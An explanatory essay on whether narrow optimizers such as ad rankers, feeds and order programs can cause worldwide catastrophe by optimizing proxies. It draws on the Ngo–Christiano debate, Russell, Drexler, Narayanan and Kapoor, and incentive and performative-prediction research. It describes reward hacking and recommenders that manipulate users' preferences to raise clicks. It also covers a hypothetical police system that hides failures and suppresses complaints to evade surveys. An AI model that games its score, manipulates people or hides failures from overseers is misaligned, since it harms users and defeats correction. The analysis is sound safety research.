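# Can an AI system with a narrow range of actions cause a worldwide catastrophe by optimizing the wrong measure?

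## What a narrow optimizer is and what the dispute is about

An optimizer is a system that chooses its actions to score high on some measure, or that a company or a training process has selected because it scores high. A narrow optimizer can take only one or a few kinds of action. Advertising platforms use narrow optimizers to decide which ad a person sees, and brokers use them to decide when and how to sell a client's shares. The measure is nearly always a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true objective, because what the owners and the public want from advertising or from a stock market is hard to put into a number. The dispute is over how much harm a system with so few options can do by pursuing its proxy very well.

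### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People also optimize proxies, and New Zealand's hospitals provide a well-measured case. In 2009 the government told them to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours, using that percentage as a proxy for prompt, decent care. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined six years of records from four hospitals and 68 staff interviews. Patients did move through faster in the first 18 months, but after that gaming increased. Staff signed patients out on the computer while they were still in the department. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% would be expected at exactly 360, the six-hour limit, but at one hospital the share reached 24%. Another hospital sent patients with a family doctor's referral straight to a short-stay unit but still counted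 them as emergency visits, so by 2012 about a quarter of its emergency patients had officially stayed less than 15 minutes. That hospital's score rose from 55.5% to 97.8%.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who had targets for the money supply in mind. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains how a target spoils a measure. The measure tracks an outcome in past data, a government turns it into a target, and the people who produce the data change what they do. The same thing can happen without people or any intention to cheat, because a search procedure that keeps whatever scores well will keep tricks that only raise the score along with real improvements.

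*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts cases of proxy optimization by what happens as selection on the proxy gets more intense. Under "benign" Goodhart, more selection keeps helping. Under "weak" Goodhart, the link between the proxy and the true objective fades until more selection no longer helps. The worrying kind is "strong" Goodhart, or proxy divergence, in which raising the proxy further lowers the true objective. Roughly, the outcome depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from extreme merit or from extreme error in the measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates proxy divergence with two curves that rise together until the true objective drops, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising.

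The New Zealand target probably never got that far, and looks more like the weak case with some harmful side effects. Tenbensel and colleagues doubt that the early gains would have happened without the target, but they found that staff morale and trust in the data declined as the gaming spread.

### An ad ranker and an order program

An ad ranker that earns money by the click is one example of a narrow optimizer. When someone opens an app, the platform holds an auction among the ads that could fill the slot. In the mobile network behind *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), the platform holds a new auction for every minute the person stays, and advertisers pay only for clicks. The ranker predicts those clicks. Spotify's ranker, for example, estimates the probability that a listener will click each eligible ad. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning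 Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) explains that, for campaigns that aim at clicks, the system then bids more or less depending on how that estimate compares with the ad's average click rate over the past 24 hours, up to the advertiser's maximum. Clicks are a proxy for the true objective, which is something like people hearing about things they are glad to have bought, advertisers getting customers worth the price, and nobody being worse off for having looked at the screen.

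Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares by the close of trading. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a program sells them in small pieces through the day. The fund judges the program against a target, such as the volume-weighted average price of all that day's trades in the share. This proxy fails if the program's own sales make up most of the day's trading, because the average then mostly reflects the prices of those sales, and the program will land close to its target however far it has driven the price down.

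An action is a single choice, such as showing a particular ad or sending an order. The action space is the set of actions open to the system at a given step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues define it formally as a function that assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training changes the policy but not the action space. So "it can only pick ads" describes the system's action space, but not which ads it will pick, for whom, or in what order.

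### Four things that "narrow" can mean

Some writers call a system "narrow" when it is highly competent in only a few areas. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, warns that a malicious expert could make a weapon using a model that is superhuman at biology and mediocre elsewhere. That danger comes from misuse of a model with narrow skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, explains that a developer can restrict what a system can work out and can separately restrict its "affordances", the actions it can take. The dispute about narrow optimizers concerns systems with a narrow range of actions, such as an ad ranker that may contain a great deal of information about people but can only use it to choose an ad.

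Even when it describes only a system's actions, "narrow" can refer to either the range of tasks the system can handle or its power to affect its surroundings. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score these separately, among other scales, as generality and efficacy, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy depends on the agent's degree of control and on whether its environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that humans have to act on the outputs before anything happens. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, scores 1 on both scales. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than a Waymo driverless car on generality (3 versus 2) but lower on efficacy (2 versus 4).

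An ad ranker would presumably score about 2 for efficacy, since its actions are limited and people have to do the clicking. The order program is harder to score because a market isn't a physical space, yet its orders become trades without human action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions, which shows how much efficacy can vary within the same subject. Their grid doesn't include the number of people affected, though they suggest scale and speed as possible additions. They judge highly specialized agents "unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors", but they also expect efficacy to rise sharply when an agent is added to a service with hundreds of millions of users. The omission matters here because an ad ranker on a large platform fits both descriptions.

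It helps to split things further, into four properties.

A system's breadth is the number of kinds of action it can take. The ad ranker has one kind, filling a slot with an ad, even if thousands of ads compete for the slot. The order program has two or three: buy or sell orders of some size and price, and cancellations. Both systems are narrow in this sense.

A system's reach is the parts of the world its actions affect. Neither the ad system nor the trading system looks narrow in reach. The ads people see affect what they buy, which firms survive, and perhaps what they believe. A share's price affects the value of every fund that holds it, loans secured by it, and the decisions of other trading programs.

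Leverage is how much the world changes per action. The ad ranker has very little, because most ads get no response. Meta (2025) describes clicks and purchases as very sparse among the billions of daily interactions between its users and ads. An order's leverage depends on the state of the market. A sale that barely affects the price on a busy morning can move it a long way when buyers are scarce. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the area over which people feel the harm. A mild harm with a huge radius can give the same product as a severe harm with a small one, but the two call for quite different precautions.

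The last property is the time span over which results count towards an action's score. For a ranker that learns from clicks, this is seconds or minutes, or somewhat longer if purchases count too. Meta says it wants future versions to capture "long-term value", among other things. For the order program, the span ends when the order ends, usually the same day. Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate result, so a ranker trained that way gets no credit for making a person easier to tempt next month.

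But companies usually add a second selection process around the ranker, A/B testing, in which they give some users version A and others version B, then keep the version with the better results. This outer loop is slower and can take weeks of results into account. In the comments under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that Facebook's newsfeed steers the future towards political polarization, in a weak sense. Paul Christiano, also an AI researcher, replied that it does so in about the way a toaster steers the world towards more toast, because polarization is a by-product and a better feed wouldn't be better at producing it. He thought A/B testing was much closer to real steering, because scaling it up to more users and longer periods would push the world towards whatever the test selects for.

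### Counting the choices

Choosing one of 1,000 ads takes only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), so ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any ad. But a system that makes a billion such choices a day has 1,000^1,000,000,000 possible daily sequences, a 1 followed by three billion zeros. Recording one day's sequence would take about 1.25 gigabytes.

The round numbers are realistic. Meta (2024) reports that its system narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand before the final ranking. Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) reports that retrieving and ranking thousands of ads takes milliseconds. Choosing from ten million ads instead of 1,000 would raise the information in each choice only from 10 bits to about 23.

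Neither the 10 bits that one side cites nor the three billion zeros that the other cites settles the dispute, because the number of options a system has doesn't determine how much it can change the world. Swapping two shoe ads between two strangers creates a new sequence but leaves the world almost exactly as it was. Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, but AlphaGo still scores 1 for efficacy because its moves affect nothing outside the game. Conversely, a floodgate that can only be open or shut takes one bit to control and can flood a valley.

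The number of possible sequences matters only if some process selects among them, or among the policies that generate them, by their combined results. A ranker that scores each ad by its own chance of a click scores 1,000 options a billion times, a trillion evaluations in all, and never compares one whole day's sequence of ads with another. An outer loop does select by combined results to a small extent, but it tries only a handful of versions, a tiny fraction of those possible.

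### How large a harm

Hardly anyone doubts that an ad ranker or an order program can do local harm. The ranker can show more miracle cures to a person who clicks on them, who then buys one, and the order program can get a fund a poor price on a sale. Large harm affects many people or a whole market, but it stays within one country or lasts a short time. A world-scale failure is serious harm across many countries, or to a system on which most people depend, such as payments or the food trade. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

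Many of the arguments fail to address the opposing claim because the parties have different sizes of harm in mind. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) responds to the objection that recommender systems haven't collapsed society. It concedes this, then cites increased polarization, damage to shared knowledge, and the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Even if all of that is right, it is evidence of large harm, perhaps approaching world-scale failure in the case of polarization, but not of the collapse the objection was about. The paper's better answer is that there may have been no catastrophe so far because these systems are too weak or too new, and that by the time proof arrives, the technology may be too entrenched to fix easily.

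Ngo challenged Christiano by asking whether feeds like Facebook's would be very concerning "from a longtermist perspective", one that judges by effects on the very long-run future. A person can believe that feeds polarize whole countries and still answer no. The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous, since Skalse and colleagues apply it to driverless cars, algorithmic trading and content recommendation, which covers anything from a fatal collision to a failed market. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call most published examples of reward hacking (high proxy scores with poor real results) benign, and expect catastrophe to come from extraordinary competence.

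### The three positions

The first position is that narrowness limits the harm, because a system that can only show ads or place orders can do only what ads and orders can do, and people can notice the damage and change the system. The second is that a narrow system can have broad effects, so one kind of action is enough if it influences what billions of people read or the prices at which everyone trades. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues this about social media feeds. The third is that few deployed systems are actually narrow, because a system with a narrow job can often take many more kinds of action than the job suggests.

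## The case that narrowness bounds the harm

A 2021 essay by Ngo contains the most developed argument that narrow systems can do only limited harm. He and Christiano had their exchange about Facebook's newsfeed under that essay. Ngo was responding to a scenario Christiano had described two years earlier, in which human reasoning slowly loses influence to automated systems that people select by trial and error, and easily measured goals come to determine society's direction. Companies' systems learn to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police systems learn to create a false sense of security by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano called this a "slow-rolling catastrophe", but Ngo doubted that narrow systems could cause it.

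### Ngo's argument from generality

The argument comes down to four premises:

1. To push a measurable score to an extreme while inventive people try to stop it, a system has to take account of many things that nobody measures.
2. Taking account of them requires reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's.
3. Developers could train a system that general to pursue subtler goals than a measurable score.
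4. Harm on a catastrophic scale would provoke that kind of opposition.

If all four hold, a system that can't reason generally will lose to its opponents, and a system that could beat them needn't be optimizing a crude proxy. Ngo allows that a general system might learn the wrong goals and then deceive people or resist correction, but that is the familiar worry about misaligned general AI and doesn't depend on narrowness.

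A hypothetical police program shows why the first premise is appealing. The program can only decide where patrol cars go, and it scores well when few people report crimes. It might learn to neglect certain districts until residents stop calling. Researchers could expose this with a survey asking people whether they had been robbed. To avoid exposure and keep its high score, the program would have to foresee the survey and counter it using only patrol cars. Ngo asks how a law enforcement AI would prevent such surveys, and how anyone would train a system on whether a type of extortion leads to an arrest months later. Unlike clicks, arrests come late, if at all, and circumstances may have changed by then.

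Still, the premise is too strong, because blind selection sometimes beats inventive opponents. Bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another without reasoning. They are numerous and reproduce fast, and each drug quickly kills the susceptible ones. An optimizer might similarly get past human countermeasures if it had plenty of quick feedback about which attempts succeed.

Ngo makes a similar exception for manipulation, because huge numbers of people can supply detailed feedback, manipulating one person doesn't depend much on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough that old data stay useful. An ad ranker meets those conditions fairly well. So general reasoning seems necessary where feedback is slow or scarce, as when hiding a failure from next year's survey, but not for learning which headline makes people angry enough to click.

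### Broad knowledge with one kind of action

Like "narrow", the word "general" in the second premise can describe what a system understands or what it can do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report by the engineer Eric Drexler, illustrates the difference with a translation program, which turns one text into another and then stops. Deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering could make it a better translator, but it would still only output text.

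Drexler proposes that people could get what they want from advanced AI through many bounded services, including services that develop new services, without building any agent that has open-ended goals. He gives several reasons to expect even a superhuman service to stay bounded. Optimizing a translator for both quality and efficiency concentrates its computation on translating, so stronger optimization tends to reduce the resources it uses. An AI system's usual reasons to protect itself or accumulate resources come from goals about the indefinite future, but a translator's task ends with the last sentence of the text. Drexler also separates development from use. The translator that customers use doesn't redesign itself, so its developers can test a stable product before they release it.

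A system could have all the reasoning power that Ngo thinks necessary and still be able to take only one kind of action. Ngo's second premise is about competence, so it doesn't rule out harm from such a system.

How worrying that combination is depends on what the score measures. A translator can be scored on the quality of its text, but an ad ranker's score depends on what a person does next. Drexler argues that optimizing an AI adviser for results favors manipulating the client's decisions. He proposes optimizing the advice for how well things would go if the client followed it, regardless of whether the client does. That remedy isn't available for a ranker that earns money per click, because its score depends on the person's decision to click.

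Drexler lists "seductive and addictive applications" among the risks of AI services, and he thinks competition may favor systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". His account gives good reasons to think that a bounded service won't scheme, but not that the service will be good for anyone. In a retrospective four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his account still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very unlike anything he had anticipated.

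### Whether a general system would have a better goal

People can learn a new task from a few examples and follow vague instructions. Ngo infers from this that the more general AI systems become, the easier it will be to train them towards vague targets, so they won't be limited to crude measurable ones.

Christiano replied that a system's ability to understand a goal doesn't determine which goal it acquires in training. Suppose developers reward a system whenever a person approves of its work. It might learn to follow that person's instructions, or it might learn to do whatever the person would rate highly. These two goals lead to different behavior once the system can fool the person.

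Ngo's best response is that some measurements are too expensive to use in training but affordable for judging a finished system. Whole academic fields might spend years studying what a powerful deployed system does, and a system that never trained on their judgments would have had no practice at gaming them. Another commenter suggested that these measurements might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the ones used in training.

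Christiano expected a smaller gap. He thought 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans would be a realistic training set. He pointed out that if training already works on tasks from one second to one month long, it has covered a factor of more than two million in task length, and going from a month to two years adds only a factor of 24. He put the chance that developers who really try will get a benign result between 25% and 75%, depending on whom he was arguing with.

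This matters less for an ad ranker, because the premise is only about what developers *could* do. If a ranker were general enough to learn a subtler goal, its developers would lose a technical excuse for training it on a proxy such as clicks, but a company that earns money by the click would still have a commercial reason to do so.

### What survives Christiano's reply

Christiano also objected that he had never been talking about narrow systems. He said he hadn't mentioned narrowness or agency, and that the systems in his scenario do understand the world in detail. Humans do the trial and error, because they don't know how the systems work and have to choose among them by their results. Ngo then added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread Christiano in the section on his argument and no longer fully endorsed it, though he left it up for reference. Later in the discussion,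 Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument as he now understood it.

So the argument does not rebut Christiano, who can agree that the catastrophe he describes would require general reasoning. His agreement makes the argument more useful for judging ad rankers and order programs. Christiano conceded that even A/B testing can steer the very long-term future only once there is "some kind of generalization", meaning that systems apply what they learned on short tasks to much longer ones.

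A narrower claim still holds, which is that a system that lacks general reasoning and learns only from quick results can't run a long campaign against people who are trying to stop it. Ngo gives a reason to doubt that a slow outer loop would make up for these limits. He argues that most of the optimizing people do comes from deliberate design and from trials lasting days or weeks, and that very little comes from trials lasting a year, because they are so slow.

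Trading is a partial exception. Ngo thought that increasing one's wealth over 100 minutes has very little to do with increasing it over a year. Christiano agreed, except for domains like day trading, where a trader can value every holding at its current market price. A program that learns to make money over minutes may therefore learn methods that also work over months. That gives a trading program a longer effective span than the patrol program, but only for making money, and it still would not have learned how to deal with a regulator.

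### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the skeptics' position that doesn't rely on gaps in AI systems' understanding. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes a system's capability from its power, defined as its ability to modify its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to prevent this from giving systems more power. Their methods include the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires, automatic cut-offs at preset safety thresholds, and designs that let people reverse a system's actions. On this view, an ad ranker with access only to ad slots would have limited power however capable it became.

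Narayanan and Kapoor also consider systems that maximize a single measure over a long period. Their example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents of this design to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

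That argument is persuasive when the failure is obvious, as when anyone watching can see that the boat isn't racing. But when an ad ranker raises clicks by showing people things they later regret buying, the company's main measure goes up, so the test meant to catch the failure doesn't detect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that subjects in existing tests of persuasion have little or nothing at stake, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. If they are right, there is a limit to what a single manipulative ad could get someone to do. The prediction is less reassuring about clicks, because people give up almost nothing by clicking.

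In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they keep their earlier framework but change some of its emphasis. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. They also admit that they should have stressed resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

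A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption also does little to protect against ad rankers, which platforms adopted years ago. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, wrote that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursively self-improving AI. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling resilience the most neglected defense and arguing that it must become central.

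### Breadth or competence

Skeptics often treat as one the claims that a narrow system has too few options to cause a worldwide catastrophe, that it has no model of the wider world, and that it can't resist correction. These claims need to be assessed separately because each could be false for a different reason.

The "too few options" argument is about breadth, and its great advantage is that it still holds as the system gets smarter, as long as something outside the system enforces the limit. But limiting the number of options doesn't limit how many people the system affects or how much each action can do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data, and they treat this mainly as a problem of concentrated power. An ad ranker on a dominant platform has far fewer options than that agent, but it may affect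 about as many people.

The claim that a narrow system has no model of the wider world is about its competence, and it is the claim most likely to go out of date. A platform could start using a large general-purpose model to choose ads for the same slots tomorrow. The claim would then be false, even though the system's range of actions had not changed.

A narrow system can't resist correction partly because its range of actions is limited and partly because its competence is. A ranker can't copy itself to another server or lock out its engineers, because neither is among its actions. In principle it could influence those engineers, or the voters who might want to regulate it, through what it shows them. To do that on purpose, it would need to understand who they are and what they might do, and it would need a score that counts results months later. Myopic training rules out such a score,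 and Drexler's bounded tasks remove the incentive in a similar way. The people who profit from a ranker may well resist correcting it, including through legal action.

### Harm that nobody opposes

Ngo's case for general reasoning depends on the system having somebody to outwit. A crude system is enough to cause harm that is slow or that nobody notices. Suppose a feed makes two billion people each lose one minute of sleep a night. No user would notice, but together they would lose about 3,800 years of sleep every night. Large unnoticed harm doesn't require any intelligence, either. Chlorofluorocarbons, once a standard refrigerant, damaged the ozone layer for decades before scientists worked out what was happening.

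Ngo answers with the fourth premise, that society would intervene against an unprecedented harm. He argues that even if an AI app were as addictive as heroin, people would learn about the danger and find tools to avoid it, as many people avoid heroin now. He expects a large public health problem at worst.

That depends on people tracing the harm to its cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of social media suggests they may not. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts social media feeds with transport, where investigators can usually connect an accident to a faulty product and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from feeds is extremely hard to attribute, and the research remains contested. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future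 uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Ad rankers belong with social media. Order programs fall in between, since everyone can see a price collapse within minutes but may argue about its cause for years.

It seems to me that this objection settles that a narrow system can do large harm, but is a much weaker argument that one can cause a catastrophe.

A harm that large is hard to miss, even when its cause is disputed, so people can start looking for the cause. And if the harm is only a by-product, as in Christiano's comparison with a toaster, better optimization needn't produce more of it. The skeptics' case is weaker where the harm itself raises the score. If people who sleep badly scroll and click more, ordinary training on clicks will favor whatever keeps them awake, without the system having to plan or outwit anyone.

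## The case that narrow levers move broad systems

Stuart Russell thinks social media feeds are a case in which the harm does raise the score. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* describes an algorithm that picks posts to maximize click-through, the probability that a person clicks on a post they see. Russell says the algorithm can raise that probability by changing what people like, as well as by learning it: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." A feed can more reliably show predictable people posts they will click on. Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. That would be a world-scale failure caused by a system that can only pick posts.

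A user's predictability benefits the platform only if it brings clicks. A person who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. Suppose a woman clicks on half of the cooking videos in her feed and half of the political ones. The feed gets a click half the time, whichever kind it shows her. If her tastes shift so that she clicks on 20% of the cooking videos and 80% of the political ones, a feed that shows her only politics gets a click 80% of the time.

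Russell's argument requires that what the feed shows people changes them, that the changed people bring in a higher score than they would have otherwise, and that the training process detects this gain and attributes it to the choices that caused the change. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post about the passage, grants that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubts that any system did so at the time. Changing people is hard, so the gain might be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from better predicting what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's tastes from informing them. A feed that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may get more clicks on later videos even if that person would have liked the channel all along.

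### Whether changed people raise the score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a test that needs only a diagram. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its score, and one for each other thing that matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. The system can have an incentive to control something, such as a person's opinions, only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the score. A feed has such a path, because its posts affect the opinions a person holds later, and those opinions affect clicks. An order program has one too, because its orders affect what other traders expect, and their expectations affect the prices it gets.

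The definition behind the test compares two expected scores. One is the score under the system's best policy. For the other, leave everything as it is under that policy, except that the person has the opinions they would have formed after some different choice of posts. Writing O for opinions, d for the different choice and U for the score, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over opinions if, under every optimal policy,

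E[U with O as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues prove that without the path this incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers. With the path, some set of numbers produces it.

This separates incentives from by-products. A feed might score higher if people had arrived with different opinions, but it has no incentive to control those opinions, because nothing it shows can affect what people thought beforehand. It also has no incentive to make people lose sleep, even if they lose a lot because of it, unless tired people click differently.

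The diagram also suggests a fix, which is to score the feed on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the person's original tastes, instead of on real clicks. The feed could then raise its score by showing things the person likes, but not by changing the person. The prediction has to leave out the influence of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how people respond to posts offered one at a time. A platform would find this awkward to maintain. People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, so the model would become outdated, and updating it on clicks from the live feed would let the feed's influence back in.

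The test can't compare the strengths of two incentives, and whoever draws the diagram has to know which arrows belong in it. So it shows that a click maximizer can gain by changing people, but it can't answer the question raised in the blog post of whether the gain is big enough to matter.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a customer to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Their central quantity is performative risk, the average error a model makes on people as they are once the model is in use:

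PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the model's settings, ℓ is its error on a single case Z, and D(θ) is the population that results from using the model with those settings. Because θ affects both ℓ and D(θ), changing it can reduce the error by making the predictions fit people better or by making people easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, which is easy to adapt to a feed. Suppose half of the readers would otherwise click on a political headline 70% of the time, and the other half 30% of the time. The model predicts each reader's click rate. For every percentage point the prediction is above or below 50%, the actual rate shifts a fifth of a point in the same direction, perhaps because the feed shows more politics to readers it expects to click. The results for the half that clicks more are below, and those for the other half mirror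 them.

| How the platform chooses the model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains once, on readers left alone | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrains until nothing changes | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Picks the lowest error after deployment | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

A platform that notices its first model is off will retrain it on the new data. The prediction rises to 74%, the readers' actual rate moves to 74.8%, and after a few more rounds both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its prediction matches the actual rate, but a different model has a lower error. That model predicts 83.3%, which is almost seven points too high, but its error is lower because the exaggerated prediction moves readers towards a more predictable rate, a small example of the mechanism Russell describes.

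The effect is also fairly weak with these numbers. Exaggerating cuts the error by only about 2% compared with the stable model. The readers move 6.7 points in total, and five of those come from ordinary retraining, which doesn't select for a change in the readers. A stronger influence would change those proportions.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the error function is well-behaved enough and the population isn't too sensitive to the model, and that it can fail to settle if either condition doesn't hold. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to models with a strong influence. If the data contain a stable signal, suitably regularized retraining converges on the direction of that signal, even when the model's own influence is far larger. So even a strong feedback loop can settle. But a feed that has settled can still be wrong about people's interests.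 *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a system that rarely shows someone a category gathers little evidence about their interest in it, and so may keep a mistaken estimate until an outside campaign shows them that category.

### Measuring the power to shift people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn the idea into a measure of a company's power over the people who use its system:

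P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every person u in U.

U is the population, and F is the set of models the company could deploy. For each person u, z(u) is some piece of data about them now, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the company deployed model f. The formula averages the size of the change over everyone, then takes the largest average that any model in F could produce.

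Suppose a platform has four viewers, who watch 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes of political video a day, and it could switch to either of two new rankers. With the first, they would watch 12, 16, 30 and 42 minutes, an average change of 2 minutes. With the second, they would watch 25, 20, 45 and 50 minutes, an average change of 10. The platform's performative power over political viewing is the larger average, 10 minutes per viewer, and the formula doesn't include the number of rankers available.

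The measure covers what a company could do, whether or not it does it, and counts welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Its main use here is to set a ceiling on the reward for manipulation. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, which means fitting a model to past data, from steering, which means choosing a model for the behavior it will bring about. They list A/B testing as one way to steer. They then prove that

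PR(learning) ≤ PR(steering) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in a person's data. If P is close to zero, a company that steers can do hardly any better than one that only learns, and Russell's argument has nothing to work with.

In their theoretical market, power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each individual, and it falls when people have alternatives. It drops to zero with even two companies, if they offer perfect substitutes. Real platforms are not perfect substitutes, because a person's friends and history are on one and not another.

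Hardt and colleagues estimated a search platform's power from an earlier study of search ads, in which the order of the ads affected which ones people clicked. They put it at at least 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21% over the baseline. This is decent evidence that rankings affect what people do in the next few seconds, but it doesn't show whether rankings change what people want a month later.

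People can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their original opinions. Under one such policy, which adapts as the person's opinion drifts, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting that opinion. But the person has to notice the drift, and they consume less content as a result of the policy.

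### The objection from myopic training

Suppose a man clicks on 10% of the cooking videos in his feed and 8% of the political ones, but would click on 15% of the political ones after seeing 30 of them. Showing him those 30 instead of cooking videos loses 0.6 clicks on average. After that, each political video gets 0.05 more clicks than a cooking video would, so the feed recovers the lost clicks within 12 videos and gains clicks from then on. Myopic training credits each video only with its own click, so a ranker trained that way keeps showing him cooking videos and never learns the plan that gets more clicks overall.

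This is the main objection to Russell's argument, because many rankers have been trained in roughly this way. The evidence was unclear even in 2021. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to the blog post, pointing out that Facebook had at least experimented with using reinforcement learning, which can credit an action with later rewards, to decide when to send notifications. The commenter conceded that a myopic method might have done just as well.

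Myopic training prevents only the changes that require a short-term loss first. If the man had started out clicking on 11% of the political videos, a myopic ranker would have shown him politics from the first day, and his taste for it would have grown anyway.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define an incentive as present if some behavior would raise the score, and as hidden if the learning system would never pick up that behavior more often than chance, however long it trained. Myopic training hides the incentive to change people without removing it, so a change elsewhere in the training setup could reveal it. The researchers built two very simple "unit tests" to see whether this happens.

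In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing 0.5 instead of zero adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number now, but going above 0.5 makes the error smaller in the next round. Krueger and colleagues first trained the program in the ordinary way, adjusting it to reduce the error in each round. It kept its guesses low and passed the test.

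Then they added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The score was still the error, taken from the last round of each interval. With a large population, the programs often learned to make the high guess.

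The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the current round's reward, so it ought to defect every time. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent has begun to invest in its future circumstances. The agents almost never failed without an outer loop but often did with one, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

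Agents learned to cooperate even when the outer loop replaced them after every round, so they can't have done so only because the loop evaluates them over a longer period than the training inside it does. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is now receiving the reward for that. If one agent in a group of cooperators switches to defecting, it gains half a point and the loop copies it. In the next round, its score drops to −1/2, below the cooperators' 0, so the defection doesn't spread.

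Krueger and colleagues checked the two explanations separately. An outer loop that used reinforcement learning on the summed rewards produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning, a standard method, was set to ignore future rewards and run with no outer loop. It mostly cooperated by the end of 10 of 30 runs, although only from a starting point chosen to favor cooperation. So training a system to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee that it will act myopically.

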